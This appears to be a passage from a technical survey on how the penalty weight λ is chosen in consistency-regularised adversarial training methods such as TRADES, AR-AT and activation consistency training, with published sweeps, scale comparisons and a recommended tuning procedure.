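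Even a faultless answer to the clean prompt can be the wrong target if the added text contains useful information. A user who suggests an answer is sometimes right, and a model that always ignores the suggestion cannot learn from it. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) tests both ACT and BCT and concludes that they make models follow cues less without teaching them which cues to trust.

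## How the weight of the penalty is chosen

Activation consistency training multiplies its penalty by 0.0001, while AR-AT multiplies its own by 30 or 100. The two methods measure distance on different scales, and the weight λ has to correct for the scale as well as balance the penalty against the classification loss. AR-AT's weight can therefore be a million times larger without its penalty having a million times more influence.

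### What λ trades

When the penalty weight λ is 0, the penalty has no effect. As λ grows, training brings the activations of clean and perturbed inputs closer together, but classification accuracy falls. At very large values, the easiest solution is to give every input the same activations, which makes the penalty zero but leaves the network unable to tell the classes apart.

A rough calculation shows when this solution becomes attractive. With ten equally common classes, a constant network can do no better than give each class a probability of 0.1. Its cross-entropy is ln 10 ≈ 2.3 and its penalty is zero. Suppose a useful network has a cross-entropy of 0.5 and a penalty of P. The constant network has the lower total loss if

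0.5 + λP > 2.3, or λ > 1.8 / P

The limit on λ is 0.28 for P = 6.4 and 33 for P = 0.055. These limits are only approximate, because training doesn't jump from one solution to the other and a useful network can also lower P without collapsing. But they show that a λ safe for one penalty can be far too large for another.

Output penalties have the same two extremes. In Zhang and colleagues' example of alternating labels, the best solution for TRADES approaches the classifier that matches every label as λ falls to zero. As λ grows without limit, the solution approaches the classifier that always gives the same answer.

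With a frozen target, as in ARREST or activation consistency training, a very large penalty weight λ would make the new network copy the old one. FARE is already at this extreme because it has no classification loss.

### The published weights

Lee and colleagues give MRnet's hyperparameters only in their published code. Zhang and colleagues set MPAT's weight to 1. For logit pairing, Kannan and colleagues found that any weight between roughly 0.2 and 1 worked on MNIST, and most weights from 0.5 to 1 worked on SVHN. With weights above 2, pairing was no better than adversarial training alone. They give no weight for ImageNet, where they got their main result.

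| Method | What the penalty measures | λ |
|---|---|---|
| MRnet | Half the squared distance, last hidden layer | Not stated in the paper |
| MPAT | Half the squared distance, last hidden layer | 1 |
| Logit pairing | Squared distance between logits | 1 (MNIST), 0.5 (SVHN) |
| TRADES | KL divergence between outputs | 1 or 6 |
| Jin and Rinard, output term | Squared distance between logits | 0.8, rising to 8 |
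| Jin and Rinard, Hamming term | Units that switch on or off | 2,400, rising to 24,000 |
| AR-AT | Cosine distance, late layers | 30 (ResNet-18), 100 (WideResNet) |
| ARREST | Cosine distance, late layer | 50 |
| Activation consistency training | Squared distance, all layers | 0.0001 |

The largest weight is 240 million times the smallest.

### Why the numbers can't be compared

MRnet's final distance between clean and perturbed activations was 3.57, over 1,024 units. Its penalty was therefore

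½ · 3.57² = 6.4

For AR-AT, Waseda and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.945 between clean and adversarial activations, which gives a cosine distance of

1 − 0.945 = 0.055

The first number is 116 times the second. A weight of 1 on MRnet's penalty would add 6.4 to the loss, while a weight of 100 on this cosine distance would add 5.5. (AR-AT's actual penalty passes the adversarial activation through a predictor first, so it may be smaller.)

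Most of this difference comes from the length of the vectors. If two activations both have length r, half their squared distance is exactly

½ ‖a − a′‖² = r² · (1 − cosine similarity)

The two penalties are the same when r = 1. With r = 10.8, a cosine similarity of 0.945 gives 6.4, as in MRnet. Normalising the activations to length one would therefore require a λ about 116 times larger to keep the penalty's contribution to the loss the same.

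Averaging has an even larger effect. Dividing MRnet's penalty by its 1,024 units reduces it from 6.4 to 0.006, so λ must be 1,024 times larger to compensate. Papers don't always make this choice clear. Jin and Rinard define their output term only up to a constant factor, so readers can't reproduce the effect of its 0.8 weight from the formula alone.

The Hamming term needs a weight in the thousands because of how it is averaged. For each layer, the term is the square root of the summed squared differences, divided by 2n, where n is the number of units. If a fraction p of the units switch completely, the term equals √(p/n). A layer with 64 filters on a 32 by 32 image has 65,536 units. If 1% of them switch, the term for that layer is only 0.00039, and a weight of 2,400 raises it to 0.94.

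Activations in language models can reach magnitudes of 100 to 300 or more, according to Africa and Mani. They chose a weight of 0.0001 to prevent numerical overflow. If a single entry differs by 100, it adds 10,000 to the squared distance, which this weight reduces to 1. However, Africa and Mani apply the weight after squaring the differences, so it can prevent overflow only in later steps, such as computing the gradients, and not in the squaring itself.

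The same λ can give the penalty a different weight in two versions of the same method. Irpan and colleagues' formula sums the squared differences over all the entries of an activation, while Africa and Mani use the mean squared error, which normally averages over the entries. Both papers set λ to 0.0001, but for Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries, the first penalty is 4,096 times the second.

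### The TRADES sweep

Since λ has no natural scale, researchers have to try several values. Zhang and colleagues tested a range of values for TRADES with a small network on MNIST, using perturbations of up to 0.1, and with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using perturbations of up to 0.031. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD with 40 steps for MNIST and 20 for CIFAR-10.

| λ | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
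|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.41 / 91.09% | 91.31 / 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 99.38 / 92.18% | 89.56 / 37.71% |
| 0.4 | 99.35 / 93.21% | 87.91 / 41.50% |
| 0.6 | 99.33 / 93.87% | 87.50 / 43.37% |
| 0.8 | 99.31 / 94.32% | 87.11 / 44.17% |
| 1 | 99.28 / 94.75% | 87.01 / 44.68% |
| 2 | 99.29 / 95.45% | 85.22 / 48.22% |
| 3 | 99.24 / 95.57% | 83.82 / 49.67% |
| 4 | 99.16 / 95.65% | 82.90 / 50.25% |
| 5 | 99.16 / 95.65% | 81.72 / 50.64% |

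On MNIST, the penalty improves robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy as the penalty weight λ increases. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 adds 18.2 points of robust accuracy and loses 4.3 points of clean accuracy. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds 6.0 points and loses 5.3, with the step from 4 to 5 adding 0.4 of those points and losing 1.2.

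The best value of λ depends on the measure being maximised. The sum of the two accuracies, which Waseda and colleagues use to rank methods, is highest at λ = 3. The harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which Irpan and colleagues use, is low if either score is low, and is highest at λ = 4. Robust accuracy alone is highest at λ = 5, the largest value in the sweep, so its maximum may lie beyond that.

The best weight also depends on the network. On a larger WideResNet, raising λ from 1 to 6 increased robust accuracy by 7.5 points (from 49.14% to 56.61%) and reduced clean accuracy by 3.7 points, a better trade-off than on ResNet-18. *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (2023) describes 6 as a widely used setting. But *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) repeated the sweep on a ten-layer network and chose 9, which gave the highest accuracy under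 PGD.

In TRADES, clean and robust accuracy each change by more than five points between λ = 1 and λ = 5, which is more than many new methods gain over their baselines. Comparing two methods at one λ each may therefore show only that they are at different points on similar trade-off curves. Zhang and colleagues concluded that TRADES is "not very sensitive" to λ and that values from 1 to 10 give both high robustness and high accuracy, which is true in the sense that training doesn't fail.

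*On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) found that TRADES depended strongly on its hyperparameters across 45 classification problems. With the same settings for every problem, TRADES was not significantly more robust than a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image. With settings chosen for each problem, it averaged 73% robust accuracy, compared with 58% for the nearest-neighbour classifier. The experiment did not tune λ alone, so λ may explain only part of the gain.

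### AR-AT's sweep and its automatic rule

Waseda and colleagues varied λ for AR-AT from 10 to 120. The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| λ | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87.90 / 51.53% | 89.21 / 48.71% | 66.89 / 26.79% | 67.46 / 26.86% |
| 30 | 87.93 / 52.13% | 90.93 / 49.68% | 68.07 / 26.76% | 70.69 / 26.86% |
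| 50 | 87.54 / 51.27% | 91.36 / 50.51% | 67.72 / 26.52% | 71.52 / 26.46% |
| 100 | 87.06 / 50.14% | 91.29 / 52.24% | 66.19 / 26.02% | 71.58 / 28.06% |
| 120 | 86.46 / 50.15% | 91.39 / 51.94% | 65.31 / 25.71% | 71.92 / 27.31% |

In TRADES, λ trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy, but in Waseda and colleagues' experiments the two rise or fall together. On CIFAR-10, raising λ from 30 to 120 lowers both for ResNet-18, while raising it from 10 to 100 improves both for the WideResNet. This fits the earlier suggestion that a penalty with a stop-gradient acts partly as an extra classification loss. Waseda and colleagues instead adjust the trade-off by changing the perturbation size used in training.

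Cosine distance removes differences in the length of the activations, but the best penalty weight λ still depends on the network. Using ResNet-18's value of 30 for the WideResNet would lower its PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.6 points.

AR-AT's automatic rule sets α and β, the weights of the adversarial and clean classification losses, after each epoch:

α = clean training accuracy in the previous epoch, β = 1 − α

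If the network classifies 60% of the clean training images correctly, adversarial images get a weight of 0.6 and clean images get 0.4. At 95%, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, so training concentrates on adversarial images once the network classifies most clean ones correctly. The next table compares this rule with fixed weights on CIFAR-10.

| α, β | ResNet-18 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 88.91 / 51.75% | 91.39 / 49.17% |
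| 1, 0.5 | 88.55 / 52.12% | 91.48 / 49.01% |
| 1, 0.1 | 87.55 / 52.27% | 90.80 / 49.46% |
| 0.5, 1 | 89.01 / 51.37% | 91.71 / 50.35% |
| 0.1, 1 | 89.08 / 46.73% | 91.85 / 48.51% |
| Automatic | 87.93 / 52.13% | 90.81 / 52.72% |

For ResNet-18, the rule does about as well as the better fixed settings. Weights of 1 and 0.5 give the same robustness as the rule and 0.6 points more clean accuracy. For the WideResNet, the rule gives 2.4 points more robustness than the best fixed setting, but 0.9 points less clean accuracy.

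The automatic rule sets the weights of the classification losses but not λ. These weights always add up to 1, while fixed weights of 1 and 1 add up to 2, so the same λ gives the penalty twice as much weight relative to the classification losses under the rule. This could explain some of the WideResNet's gain, since that network benefits from a larger λ.

### Warm-up, schedules and gradient size

MRnet avoids an early collapse by switching its penalty on only after some ordinary training. Jin and Rinard instead increase their weights gradually. Both stay at their starting values until epoch 20 and then rise in a straight line to ten times those values at epoch 80:

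λ(t) = λ(20) · (1 + 9 · (t − 20) / 60)

At epoch 50, the output term's weight is 0.8 · 5.5 = 4.4. The smaller network used for formal proofs follows the same schedule, with starting weights of 0.4 for the output term and 9,000 for the Hamming term.

The perturbation size also grows, from 2/255 to 8/255 between epochs 10 and 35. If the network responded linearly and did not learn to reduce the penalty, this fourfold increase would make the squared distance 16 times larger and, with the tenfold rise in λ, the weighted output term 160 times larger. The learning rate peaks at epoch 40 and falls to a twentieth of its peak by epoch 80, so the largest penalty weights coincide with small updates, which may help to prevent a collapse. Jin and Rinard report no run with constant weights, so the benefit of the schedule is unknown.

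Another approach is to compare gradients, since they determine how each loss changes the network. After a short warm-up, one can measure the length of each gradient with respect to the network's weights and set

λ = c · ‖∇ classification loss‖ / ‖∇ penalty‖

With c = 1, λ scales the penalty's gradient to the same length as the classification gradient. If the classification gradient has length 2 and the penalty's has length 40, λ is 0.05. This corrects for averaging, normalisation and the size of the activations, but c still needs tuning. Recomputing λ at every step is risky because λ grows without limit as the penalty's gradient approaches zero. The two gradients can also point in conflicting directions even when their lengths match.

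The optimiser can cancel most of the effect of λ. Irpan and colleagues train with AdamW, which divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size. When the penalty is the only loss, multiplying it by 0.0001 shrinks the gradient and this measure by the same factor, so the updates hardly change unless the gradients become extremely small. This may be why one weight worked well across their model sizes, while they tuned the learning rate separately for each method. The weight matters much more when they add the BCT loss, which has a weight of 1.

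### A sound procedure

The first step is to find the right order of magnitude for λ, for example from the gradient lengths. A sweep should then space the values of λ by a roughly constant factor, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and continue until accuracy has clearly fallen on both sides of the best value. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022) did this for a different penalty on ImageNet, measuring accuracy under AutoAttack. The best weight was 0.0005, but any value from 0.0001 to 0.001 was nearly as good, so a finer search would have gained little.

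The sweep must include λ = 0, which gives a different baseline depending on the method. In AR-AT and MPAT, setting λ to zero leaves adversarial training with everything else unchanged. In MRnet and TRADES, it leaves ordinary training, because adversarial examples enter the loss only through the penalty, so these two methods need adversarial training as a second baseline.

Lee and colleagues compare MRnet, which uses the activation penalty, with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but not on MNIST. With the same architecture and dropout, the two methods reached nearly the same clean accuracy: 89.835% for MRnet and 89.837% for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and 97.327% and 97.323% on SVHN.

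Each weight needs to be tested with a strong attack, since a weak one can reverse the choice. With the C&W attack as Zhang and colleagues ran it, the TRADES WideResNet had an accuracy of 84.03% at λ = 1 and 81.24% at λ = 6, so λ = 1 looks more robust. Under PGD, accuracy was 7.5 points higher at λ = 6. Even PGD can miss differences between weights. In *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024), accuracy under 20-step PGD stayed nearly level as the weight of a different penalty rose from 1 to 5, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose and then fell.

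Researchers should choose λ on validation images held out from training, and use the test images only once, for the final model. They should also train each promising setting with several random seeds. The AutoAttack accuracy of AR-AT's WideResNet on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.5 points over five runs. If five settings were equally good and each ran once, the best would beat their average by about 0.6 points through luck alone. Researchers can then compare methods at equal robustness by plotting clean against robust accuracy for every λ.

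None of the weights in the table was chosen by the whole procedure. The TRADES sweep came closest, with a wide range, both accuracies and an estimate of the spread at each value, but it used test images and PGD, and left out zero. Waseda and colleagues tested their main results with AutoAttack over five runs, but their sweep used only PGD and also left out zero. Their "Val" set for CIFAR-10 must be the usual test set, because its 10,000 images and the 50,000 training images make up the entire dataset.

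Kannan and colleagues included adversarial training without pairing, but chose their weights using attacks that later proved too weak. Jin and Rinard tested each of their two terms without the other and ran AutoAttack on the final model, but published no sweep of the weights. Irpan and colleagues selected their models on validation data, using separate collections of prompts for the jailbreak experiments. But they varied the learning rate and reported results for only one λ.
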